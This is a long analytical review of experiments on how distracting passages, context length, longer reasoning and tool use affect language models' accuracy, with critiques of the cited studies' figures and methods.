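Random filler alone lowered some models' scores so much that hard distractors could do little further harm. Llama-3.2-1B scored 61.5% on PopQA at 128,000 tokens when the filler was about grass and sky, but 29.5% when it was random Wikipedia passages. Adding hard distractors to the random passages raised its score slightly. Qwen3-Next-80B scored half a point higher on HotpotQA when all the distractors were hard than when all were random. Qwen2.5-7B had one of the steepest drops with random filler, from 91.0% to 41.0% on PopQA when 1% of the distractors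 became hard. But the 91.0% may be a misprint, because the model scored only 74.5% with random filler at half the length.

Even where the pattern holds, accuracy falls much less than the attention the formula predicts. In the 128,000-token calculation above, attention on the gold passage drops from 80% to 10% as the first tenth of the distractors become hard, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 87.0% to 72.5%. Evidently, models can often answer correctly with little attention on the gold passage. The theory explains why the curve bends, but it doesn't predict how many answers a model will get wrong.

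In another test, Gao and colleagues sharpened Llama-3.1-8B's attention by dividing all the scores by 0.9. On a simple reading of the theory, this should favour the gold passage and raise accuracy, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it. That is plausible, but it means the test can't confirm that attention is the cause.

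### Why shortening the context helped more than filtering

In practice, a filter deletes passages instead of replacing them, so it also shortens the context. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects with two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first started with 131,000 tokens, in which 80% of the distractors were hard and 20% random, and removed only hard ones. The second started with 20% hard and 80% random distractors and removed only random ones.

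Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, whichever kind of passage was removed. The results differed only as the context shrank further, from 47,000 to 27,000 tokens. By the end, hard distractors made up 3% of the distractors in the first experiment and 97% in the second, and accuracy was clearly higher in the first. Gao and colleagues also shortened the context while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose in all three cases, and the curves largely overlapped.

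They conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from a shorter context, unless the filter removes nearly all the hard distractors. That fits the curve, which is almost flat between 20% and 80%. But a shorter context also has less text competing with the gold passage. When 80% of the distractors are hard, a context of 27,000 tokens contains about a fifth as many hard distractors as one of 131,000 tokens. In the formula, $a$ and $b$ both shrink in proportion to $T_d$, so attention on the gold passage rises even though the mix stays the same.

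The main experiment suggests that hard distractors reduce Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy more than length itself does. Going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of easy filler lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 89.0% to 87.0%. The same increase with only hard distractors lowered it from 82.5% to 62.0%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 points with easy filler and 41.5 with hard distractors, so both length and hard distractors seem to reduce its accuracy.

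Shortening the context can also remove evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compares indiscriminate cuts with cuts that remove only distractors, on three recent Claude models and GPT-5.5. On every benchmark tested, the two methods led to different conclusions about whether less context helps, sometimes opposite ones.

### The cost of length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more strictly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by adding filler with no content. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the context, the filler in the middle and the question at the end. They used arithmetic, general knowledge, coding and a simple task of adding up variables.

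With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. With 30,000 blank spaces instead of the essays, Llama lost 48 points on adding up variables, and Mistral-7B lost 30 points on arithmetic. Accuracy still fell when the information was moved next to the question.

Du and colleagues finally blocked the models' attention to the filler completely. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the filler then gets no weight, so it can't take any from the gold passage. The two models still lost between 7.9 and 50 points with 30,000 blocked tokens. Competition for attention can't explain this loss, whatever its exact cause. Du and colleagues link it to training, which leaves models less able to work with information at unfamiliar distances.

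The closed models mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 on arithmetic. Claude lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its reported scores for two other tasks are identical at every length, so its results may contain an error.

How much length harms performance probably depends on the task as well as the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2 points when looking up a fact among 128,000 tokens of easy filler, but it lost far more at 30,000 tokens on tasks that required more work on the information. In another experiment, reported in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many separate items in one prompt. Padding the items with noise more than doubled the length but left success rates broadly similar.

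### Holding length fixed

The opposite test keeps the length fixed and changes only how strongly the passages compete. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a gold passage and 19 hard distractors, then replaced 15 of the distractors with passages from the same collection that ranked far lower for the question.

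The hard distractors had cut Phi-2's rate of exact answers from 52.5% to 24.5%. Replacing all but four of them, with length held fixed, raised it to 30.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 51.5% to 22.0% and recovered to 26.5%, though that gain could be chance. Both models improved significantly on a looser measure, whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the output. Content therefore matters at a fixed length, but removing most of the hard distractors recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss. If the first few hard distractors cause most of the drop, the four that remained would be expected to keep accuracy low, although some of the remaining loss may come from length.

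Repantis and colleagues also found a more gradual decline when they added hard distractors without filler. With longer snippets, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of exact answers fell from 31.0% with no distractors to 24.0% with 79. The steep early drop therefore does not always occur, even in small models.

Distractors can also do more harm in longer texts. In *Context Rot*, a report from the retrieval company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) hid one sentence in long texts and asked 18 models about it. In one case, the sentence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the text got longer. Hong and colleagues didn't test why. Models also did better when the surrounding sentences were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays, a difference that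 neither length nor topic explains.

Newer models may be less sensitive to context length and distractor type. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs hidden in long texts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The type of distractor made no clear difference to either model. However, the shortest context was 200,000 tokens, and much of the harm could occur at shorter lengths.

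### Does attention to distractors cause the errors?

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking arithmetic problems like the one about the cat and the dog, and measured how much of its attention went to the irrelevant text as it wrote each answer. Attention to the distractor was far higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The researchers conclude that models often rely on irrelevant information.

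The comparison can't show that the attention caused the mistakes. A model that has already made an error may return to the distractor repeatedly as a result. Some problems may also be harder or have more tempting distractors, which would increase both attention and errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may even attend to a distractor in order to reject it. To test for cause, an experimenter has to change the attention and see whether the answer changes.

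Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested small open models in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using unrelated statements as distractors. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", for example, lowered the model's score for "Berlin". When they stopped the attention heads in the middle layers from attending to the irrelevant text at the point of answering, the score for the right answer barely recovered. Replacing those heads' outputs with those from a run without the distractor recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. Most of the harm in these layers must therefore have come indirectly, such as through other text that the distractor had already affected.

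A more selective intervention worked better. Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, in which attention to the irrelevant text coincided with weaker support for the right answer. Blocking that attention recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. In these heads, the distractor drew attention away from the question, and support for the right answer fell mainly because the question contributed less. This is direct evidence that competition for attention causes some errors, at least with unrelated text in small models.

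## Does longer reasoning help a model ignore distractors?

Longer reasoning sometimes helps a model ignore distractors, but not reliably. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which usually makes them more accurate. When the input contains distractors, though, more reasoning helps some models, does little for others and makes a few worse, even on problems they get right without reasoning.

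### How a distractor spreads within one answer

A model's written reasoning becomes part of its context, so the model can use a number it works out on one line in the calculation on the next. A distractor that affects one step can therefore carry over to later steps, even within a single answer.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025) gives a problem that shows how this could happen. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. How many Meat Markets does the Arts Campus have? The answer is 4 × (3 + 1) = 16, which the paper writes as 1 because it keeps numbers small by using only remainders after division by 5.

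The problem also mentions that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets. A model that starts from that 4 will calculate 5 Zion Markets and then 20 Meat Markets. Its arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it won't reveal the mistake. The model would have to reread the problem to find that it had used the wrong campus. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to do that, but also more chances to use another irrelevant number.

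There is some evidence that distractors enter the written reasoning. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images with versions of the same models trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned distractors more often, including in their wrong answers. However, a longer answer has more room to mention anything, and a distracting object in a picture may not affect a model the way a retrieved passage does.

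### More distractors and more steps

Yang and colleagues built GSM-DC, a set of artificial arithmetic problems, to control the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. They start with a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park, and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. No quantity can depend on itself, even indirectly. They pick a path through the graph to the answer, and the path's length sets the number of steps.

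The distractors are quantities outside that path. They may depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on them, so adding them doesn't change the answer. A program then turns each arrow into a sentence and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

The study tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Each prompt included five worked examples and a background section that spelled out the relevant dependencies. On five-step problems, as the number of distractors rose from one to fifteen, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

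These scores measure "step accuracy", which requires every line of the solution to be correct. The share of correct final answers stayed relatively high, so GPT-4.1 got far more than 2% of the answers right. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, since there are only five possible answers.

The large models were tested only with distractors, but Yang and colleagues tested a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, both with and without them. They trained it on problems without distractors that had up to 15 steps. Its step accuracy on new problems of similar length was 82%, and it fell to 36% when they added distractors but kept the solution paths the same. With distractors, 41% of its solutions used the right quantities and dependencies, so most of the failures came from choosing the wrong quantities or leaving out necessary ones, and relatively few from bad arithmetic alone.

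#### Does each distractor do more harm in a longer problem?

Yang and colleagues say that it does. They describe the error rate $E$ with a power law,

$$E(m; r) \propto m^{\delta(r)},$$

where $m$ is the number of distractors, $r$ the number of steps and $\delta$ the model's sensitivity to distractors. For Grok-3-Beta they report that $\delta$ rises from about 0.11 at two steps to about 0.49 at five.

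The second exponent, 0.49, doesn't fit the reported step accuracies. Grok's error rate at five steps rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would put the error rate with fifteen distractors at 215%. The curve may have been fitted to another measure of error, but the exponents are not good evidence as they stand.

A larger loss on longer problems would also be unsurprising, even if distractors do the same harm at every step, because longer problems have more steps to get wrong. Suppose distractors lower a model's chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%. If the steps are independent, accuracy falls by 9 points on two-step problems, from 90% to 81%, and by 18 points on five-step problems, from 77% to 59%.

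Some other tests can't separate these effects. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), models did worst on questions that needed four facts, but those questions also had the most distractors by design. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the solution at four steps and adding up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most of the models it tested, all of them open, remained stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and several still had perfect scores at 128. Models can evidently complete a short chain of reasoning despite many distractors when the distractors are easy to tell apart from the relevant rules. Distractors are harder to tell apart in GSM-DC because the same few shops and campuses appear in every sentence.

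None of these experiments tests whether longer reasoning helps a model ignore distractors. In GSM-DC, "depth" is the number of steps a problem requires. A test would have to give the model the same problem and vary how much it writes.

### Counting to two

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested this with very easy questions. In one, the model has an apple and an orange and must calculate how many fruits it has. One to five distractors appear between the description of the fruits and the final question. In the "Misleading Math" version, the distractors are numerical statements, such as probabilities. In "Misleading Python", they are code snippets that suggest other ways of counting. There are 2,500 questions of each kind, and the answer is always 2. The problem about the cat and the dog in Lee and colleagues' attention experiment comes from the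 same dataset.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. First, they gave each model a budget of reasoning tokens and told it to use all of them. The lowest budget was zero for the Claude and open models, while OpenAI's o-series models had only low, medium and high settings. Second, they let the models choose their own length, collected five answers to each question, ranked them by reasoning length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

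On Misleading Math, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. On Misleading Python, its accuracy fell to about 80%. Results for the other models varied a good deal, and some models reacted differently to the two methods. This table shows how accuracy on Misleading Math changes as reasoning gets longer.

| Model | Assigned budget | Model's own choice of length |
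|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Falls | Falls |
| o3 and o3-mini | Near-perfect throughout | Near-perfect, with a slight fall for o3 |
| o4-mini | Rises with several distractors | Falls slightly with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises from no reasoning to a little, then levels off | Falls |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Falls steeply |

DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop. With five distractors, about 70% of its shortest answers were correct, but only about 30% of its longest.

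The researchers also read the models' reasoning, which often began with the distractors, moved to the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. The models seemed to try to use every piece of information in the prompt. That is a sensible approach to most school problems, which rarely include numbers that the solution doesn't need.

A variant of the test shows that irrelevant text can even help. Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of $n$ share a birthday, and the model is asked how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. When models had assigned reasoning budgets, adding distractors tended to raise their accuracy, probably because the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

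Irrelevant remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, however long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning also made little difference on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, even though Gema and colleagues kept only the types of distractor they considered most challenging. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on those problems, so they may not have reasoned long enough for their accuracy to fall. Accuracy did fall with longer reasoning on the counting questions, but the distractors in those questions were designed to prompt a calculation.

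### Does long reasoning cause the errors?

As with attention to distractors, a correlation between long reasoning and wrong answers doesn't show that one causes the other. A model may write more because it is already confused or because the question is hard.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) shows that long answers can be much less accurate even without added distractors. It sorts answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% for answers of middling length and was only 44.4% for the longest tenth. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest answers were only a few percentage points less accurate than the best group. Long answers from DeepSeek-R1 are therefore often wrong, whether or not there is a distractor.

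Gema and colleagues' ranking removes differences between questions, because every question contributes one answer to each rank. But a model may still have made a mistake first and then written a longer answer. This may partly explain DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, since its accuracy showed no clear trend when the researchers assigned the reasoning budget. The two Qwen models improved with a small assigned budget, although their own longer answers were worse. On logic puzzles, too, all nine models did worse on the longer answers they chose to write, but most improved or showed no clear trend with assigned budgets.

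The results for Claude are better evidence that reasoning causes errors, because its accuracy fell even when the experimenters set the budget. A model ordered to use thousands of tokens on a one-step question might have little to write about except the distractors, so Gema and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that allowed the models to use less than the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math as the budget grew.

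In another of their tasks, Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As the model's reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which made them less accurate. Giving it 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the shift.

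Even assigning a reasoning budget doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because a model with no budget also gets a different prompt and has its thinking mode switched off. For a more exact test, experimenters could delete the line of reasoning where a distractor first affects the calculation, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. They could also stop the model at regular intervals and make it answer, to see whether it had the right answer and later changed it to a wrong one.

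#### NoisyBench's measurements

Lee and colleagues found a related pattern in NoisyBench. They sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the two were in meaning. Accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens as similarity increased. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, and if anything outputs were slightly shorter, so the extra reasoning wasn't simply a response to having more to read.

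Lee and colleagues conclude that models mistake similar distractors for useful information, and that using more reasoning tokens when distractors are present often lowers accuracy. The first claim is plausible, but the data don't establish the second, because this analysis did not vary the amount of reasoning. Similar distractors could make models both reason longer and answer wrongly, even if the extra reasoning did no harm or prevented some errors. The groups also combine all three kinds of distractor, which differ in more than their similarity to the question.

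*QMFOL* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same 576 logic tasks at each number of distractors from 0 to 20. Models generally used more tokens and made more mistakes as distractors were added. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In a control for context length, Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, close to its 76.7% without distractors, so the distractors' content is the likely cause of the decline. But here too, the distractors caused the extra reasoning, so the experiment can't show how that reasoning affected accuracy.

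Lee and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty as they increased the number of hard distractors from zero to ten. At each position $t$ in the output, they took the ten most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_{t,1}$ to $p_{t,10}$, and calculated the entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i} \log p_{t,i}.$$

Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when several are about equally likely. An answer's score uses its ten highest entropy values, and this score rose steadily as the researchers added distractors.

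This suggests that distractors make models less certain of what to write, but some of the rise could come from length if distractors also made the outputs longer. A longer text has more positions, so its ten highest values will tend to be larger even if the model is no less certain on average.

### More effort on noisy search results

SealQA, by Pham and colleagues, tests how models read search results, a very different task from counting fruit. Its hardest set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions that lead search engines to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. The researchers kept a question only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed it in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. They then ran three OpenAI reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the number in brackets.

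| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8 (2) | 2.7 (3) | 1.8 (2) |
| o4-mini | 6.3 (7) | 5.4 (6) | 4.5 (5) |
| o3 | 11.7 (13) | 17.1 (19) | 14.4 (16) |

More reasoning effort brought no reliable gain, and Pham and colleagues report similar trends for GPT-5. They conjecture that longer reasoning amplifies irrelevant information. The scores neither confirm nor refute this, because effort levels differ by only one to six questions, which chance could easily explain. With five attempts at each question at medium effort, o4-mini got 16.2% right at least once, three times its single-attempt score.

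The effort test also has no version with clean search results, so the questions may be too hard for extra reasoning to help. Given only the documents with the answer, on a larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% and o3-mini 56.7%. o3 and o4-mini also ran their own searches, so more effort may have changed what they read as well as how long they reasoned. Some of the misleading pages contain wrong answers, which makes them false sources rather than distractors.

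Pham and colleagues argue that advanced reasoning models are highly vulnerable to noisy search results. On the larger set, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% from memory and 11.0% with search results in its prompt, but another table in the paper gives 19.3% and 15.4%, a much smaller drop. For o3-mini, one table shows that search helped and the other shows that it hurt. Qwen3-235B, also a reasoning model, improved from 4.3% to 11.4% with search. It answered few questions correctly from memory, so bad results had fewer correct answers to spoil.

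### Do reasoning models lose less?

Reasoning can raise a model's score without making it any better at ignoring distractors. What matters is the loss at a given amount of reasoning $b$:

$$L(b) = A_{\text{clean}}(b) - A_{\text{distractors}}(b),$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Reasoning protects the model only if $L$ shrinks as $b$ grows.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when a red herring is added to questions from a graduate economics exam, covering 60 tasks and 38 models. Models that reason by default were much more accurate overall, but they lost as much accuracy to the red herring as models with no reasoning mode. The two groups also differ in training and size, so the comparison could hide some benefit or harm from the reasoning itself. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* also found no consistent advantage for models trained to reason. With 64 irrelevant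 rules, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got only 65% right, while two ordinary models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3, still got everything right with 128.

Varying the effort of a single model avoids that problem. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 on matched logic problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and medium and high effort kept it nearly perfect on much longer problems. The comparison did not test distractors, however. Running the same problems with and without distractors at each effort level would show whether $L$ shrinks as effort increases. A limited search found no such test on any model released since mid-2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still get worse at Gema and colleagues' counting questions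 when they reason for longer.

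## Do tool-using models lose more to distractors than single-pass models?

Two experiments have compared agents with single-pass models on the same questions, with and without distractors, and their results were mixed. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, agents lost more to distractors than the underlying models did. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, agents with a calculator lost less accuracy to distractors than the same models did without tools, while agents that answered questions from text lost slightly more in two cases out of three. However, the agents in that study made little more than one tool call per question, so the results are weak evidence about long searches.

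### Measuring amplification

Amplification is the agent's loss minus the single-pass loss:

$$\text{amplification} = \left(A^{\text{agent}}_{\text{clean}} - A^{\text{agent}}_{\text{distractors}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{single}}_{\text{clean}} - A^{\text{single}}_{\text{distractors}}\right),$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A positive result means that the distractors cost the agent more, and a negative one means that they cost it less.

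Whether tool-using models lose more to distractors can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of correct answers. Suppose distractors lower an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60% and a single-pass model's from 60% to 45%. The agent loses 20 points and the single-pass model 15, but both lose a quarter of their correct answers, so the amplification is 5 points on the first measure and zero on the second. The two measures can also give opposite results. An agent that falls from 80% to 64% loses more points than a single-pass model that falls from 50% to 38% (16 against 12), but a smaller share of its correct answers (20% against 24%).

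The drop in percentage points shows how many extra failures a user will see. The proportional drop is a fairer comparison when one system is much less accurate on clean input, since a model can't lose answers it never got right. An experimenter with results for each question could avoid this problem by taking the questions both systems answer correctly on clean input and counting how many each gets wrong when distractors are added.

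If an agent scores higher than the single-pass model on clean input but lower with distractors, it has lost more, whether the loss is measured in points, as a proportion, or on any other scale that keeps the scores in order.

### What a fair test holds equal

An agent differs from a single-pass model in many ways, so a fair test must use the same underlying model, questions and scoring for both, and keep other differences to a minimum.

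In NoisyBench's main results, hard distractors cut the seven models' scores by 55% to 92% on TauBench's retail tasks but by only 9% to 39% on its airline tasks, although both involve serving customers. Because the effect varies this much between similar tasks, comparing agents on one task with single-pass models on another can't isolate the effect of taking multiple turns.

Both models also need the same distractors and the same access to the gold passage, which is hard to arrange because an agent chooses what it reads. An experimenter could fix a set of passages for each question, give the single-pass model all of them at once, and restrict the agent's search tool to that set. With an open search tool, the agent may find more distractors. If it fetches one because an earlier distractor misled it, that is part of the amplification. Otherwise, the new distractor should also appear in the agent's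 clean run, where it lowers the baseline.

Agents often write more than single-pass models, and longer reasoning alone can change how much accuracy a model loses to distractors, as it did for the Claude models on Gema and colleagues' counting questions. A fair test would therefore match the amount of reasoning, or at least report it, and include the same warning about irrelevant text in both prompts.

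Calling tools and working over several turns are also separate changes. A third condition, in which the agent must make all its calls in one turn, would help distinguish their effects.

### NoisyBench's agents

Lee and colleagues used smolagents, an open-source library, to build agents by giving reasoning models tools such as retrievers and calculators. The agents did better than the underlying models on clean input but worse with each of NoisyBench's three kinds of distractor.

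This is the reversal in ranking described above, so it implies amplification on any scale. It is also the most direct evidence for amplification in either study. However, the researchers report only the order of the scores, not how far apart they were. The agents could have gone from one point ahead to one point behind, or from ten ahead to ten behind. If the researchers averaged the agents' scores with the harmonic mean from their main results, near-zero scores on a single dataset could also account for much of the reversal.

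They give three reasons for the agents' larger losses:

- Agents trust tool outputs and other text in the context too much, so they treat distractors as reliable evidence.
- Partial hypotheses that came from a distractor re-enter later steps, where the agent builds on them.
- Distractors corrupt the choice of tools, so the agent keeps calling retrievers and collects even more irrelevant text.

All three causes are plausible, and the second is what happened in the invented search for Clara Whitcombe. But they are Lee and colleagues' interpretation of the scores, and no experiment removes one cause while leaving the others in place. In the introduction, they write that hypotheses influenced by distractors appear to persist across planning steps, but when they discuss the experiment, they state all three causes as fact.

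To test the over-trust explanation, an experimenter could present the same passage as a tool's output or as part of the user's message, and see whether the model relies on it more when it comes from the tool. To test re-entering hypotheses, they could delete the model's notes between turns but keep the pages it has read. To test repeated calls, they could cap the number of calls, as the other study came close to doing, and see whether the extra loss disappears.

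### The tool-use tax

*Are Tools All We Need?* tests Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on 500 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 357 questions from HotpotQA. The arithmetic agents had only a calculator. The HotpotQA agents could also search sentences, read them and compare values.

Each question comes in five versions. The appendix describes "Base" as the original, unmodified text, so it is the clean condition. The other four versions add sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The additions take these forms:

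- Thematic background, such as a remark that shops often sell clips in bulk during seasonal events.
- A parallel entity, such as Marcus, who sold clips to other customers last summer.
- Hedged uncertainty, such as a report that Natalia sold clips to a number of friends.
- A paraphrase, such as a statement that her April sales reached 48 units.

The sentence about Marcus is a hard distractor. The paraphrase isn't a distractor at all, because it repeats information that the model needs.

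These additions are mild. They total 22 sentences, while most of NoisyBench's distractors contain 12,000 or more tokens. GPT-4o-mini's instructions also banned numbers from every type except the paraphrases, which could repeat only numbers already in the problem, so the sentence about Marcus gives the model no wrong number to use. The prompts for the arithmetic problems, with and without tools, also warned the models that some of the text was noise.

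#### Seven conditions

The researchers ran each model under seven conditions to find out which parts of tool use help or hurt. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy under each condition, averaged over all five versions of the questions.

| Condition | What changes | Arithmetic | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The model reasons step by step and answers | 85.44 | 74.79 |
| Format only | The prompt uses the tool-calling format, but there are no tools | 84.84 | 70.92 |
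| Empty tools | The model can make calls, but they return only a placeholder | 30.64 | 56.69 |
| Full agent | The tools work | 52.08 | 72.32 |
| One-turn agent | The tools work, but all calls must come in one turn | 47.72 | 69.97 |
| Correct answer supplied | The tool returns the right final answer | 89.20 | 93.05 |
| Clean evidence | The tools work, and the distractors are gone | 52.48 | 74.40 |

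The first four conditions form a chain, in which each step adds one part of tool use. The difference between the full agent and the model without tools is therefore the sum of three changes:

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{no tools}} = \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{protocol}} + \Delta_{\text{results}}.$$

For Qwen3-4B on arithmetic, the format lowers the score by 0.60 points, the calling protocol lowers it by another 54.20, and real tool results raise it by 21.44, for a net loss of 33.36 points. The researchers call the loss from the protocol a "tool-use tax". The other two models had net losses of about 14 to 16 points on arithmetic, but no model had a net loss above 2.5 points on HotpotQA.

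The 54.20-point loss probably overstates the protocol's effect. Under the arithmetic agent's prompt, the model must use the calculator for all arithmetic and compute nothing in its head. If the empty-tools condition used the same prompt, a model that followed its instructions had no way to get the sums it needed. Its low score would then measure the effect of a broken calculator, and part of the 21.44-point gain would come from repairing it. The two steps together lower the score by 32.76 points, which is a safer estimate of the loss from using this calculator through this prompt.

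The calculator added little to what the models could already do. Without tools, they also solved 90% to 95% of the arithmetic problems that they got right with a working tool but wrong with an empty one. On HotpotQA, this share was 88% for Qwen3-4B but only 56% for GPT-4.1-mini, so GPT-4.1-mini's tools more often supplied something that its own reasoning had missed.

#### The tax exists without distractors

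The researchers attribute the gap between agents and models without tools partly to distractors. They describe the scores as averages over the noisy versions, but the averages also include Base, so the decomposition mixes clean and noisy input. This table uses the appendix's scores for each version to separate clean from noisy input for arithmetic, in percentage points.

| Model | Input | Format | Protocol | Tool results | Net |
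|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Clean | −5.20 | −51.40 | +16.80 | −39.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | With added text | +0.55 | −54.90 | +22.60 | −31.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | −14.00 | −26.60 | +24.20 | −16.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | With added text | −12.55 | −27.90 | +25.00 | −15.45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Clean | −5.00 | −40.00 | +27.20 | −17.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | With added text | −3.70 | −37.40 | +27.90 | −13.20 |

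The agents were already far behind the single-pass models on clean problems, and the gap was smaller with the added text for all three models, so distractors can't explain it. Qwen3-4B did badly as an agent because it couldn't use the calculator well, with or without the added text.

This also explains why clean evidence raised Qwen3-4B's average on arithmetic only from 52.08% to 52.48%. Removing the distractors can't recover much accuracy if they barely reduced it.

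#### Did the agents lose more?

The four scores in the amplification formula come from the same tables. Each pair of scores in the table below shows accuracy on clean questions, then average accuracy over the four versions with added text, with the loss in brackets. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Task and model | No tools | Full agent | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 91.00 to 84.05 (6.95) | 51.20 to 52.30 (−1.10) | −8.05 |
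| Arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | 94.00 to 90.75 (3.25) | 77.60 to 75.30 (2.30) | −0.95 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.20 to 90.10 (3.10) | 75.40 to 76.90 (−1.50) | −4.60 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 75.63 to 74.58 (1.05) | 74.51 to 71.78 (2.73) | +1.68 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.75 to 84.24 (−0.49) | 84.59 to 82.63 (1.96) | +2.45 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.96 to 86.84 (1.12) | 87.11 to 86.27 (0.84) | −0.28 |

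On arithmetic, all three agents lost less than the same models without tools, and two improved slightly. On HotpotQA, both Qwen agents lost more, while GPT-4.1-mini lost about the same either way. Measuring losses as proportions instead of points doesn't change the sign of any row.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers suggest the opposite, that tool use over several turns remains "more vulnerable to distractor amplification than internal reasoning". They base this on the accuracy gap that remains between the agents and the models without tools when distractors are present. But on arithmetic that gap is wider without distractors, so it is evidence that the agents are less accurate, not that distractors hurt them more.

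Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. An amplification of 2.45 points on HotpotQA is about nine questions out of 357. The clean-evidence condition gives some idea of the variation between runs, since the agent should score roughly the same there as on Base. On arithmetic, Qwen3-4B scored between 50.0% and 53.2% with clean evidence, compared with 51.2% on Base, and Qwen3-32B scored between 78.8% and 80.0%, compared with 77.6%. If the clean-evidence scores replace Base as the agent's clean baseline, Qwen3-32B's amplification on arithmetic changes from −0.95 to about +1.4, but the other two models' values are still clearly negative.

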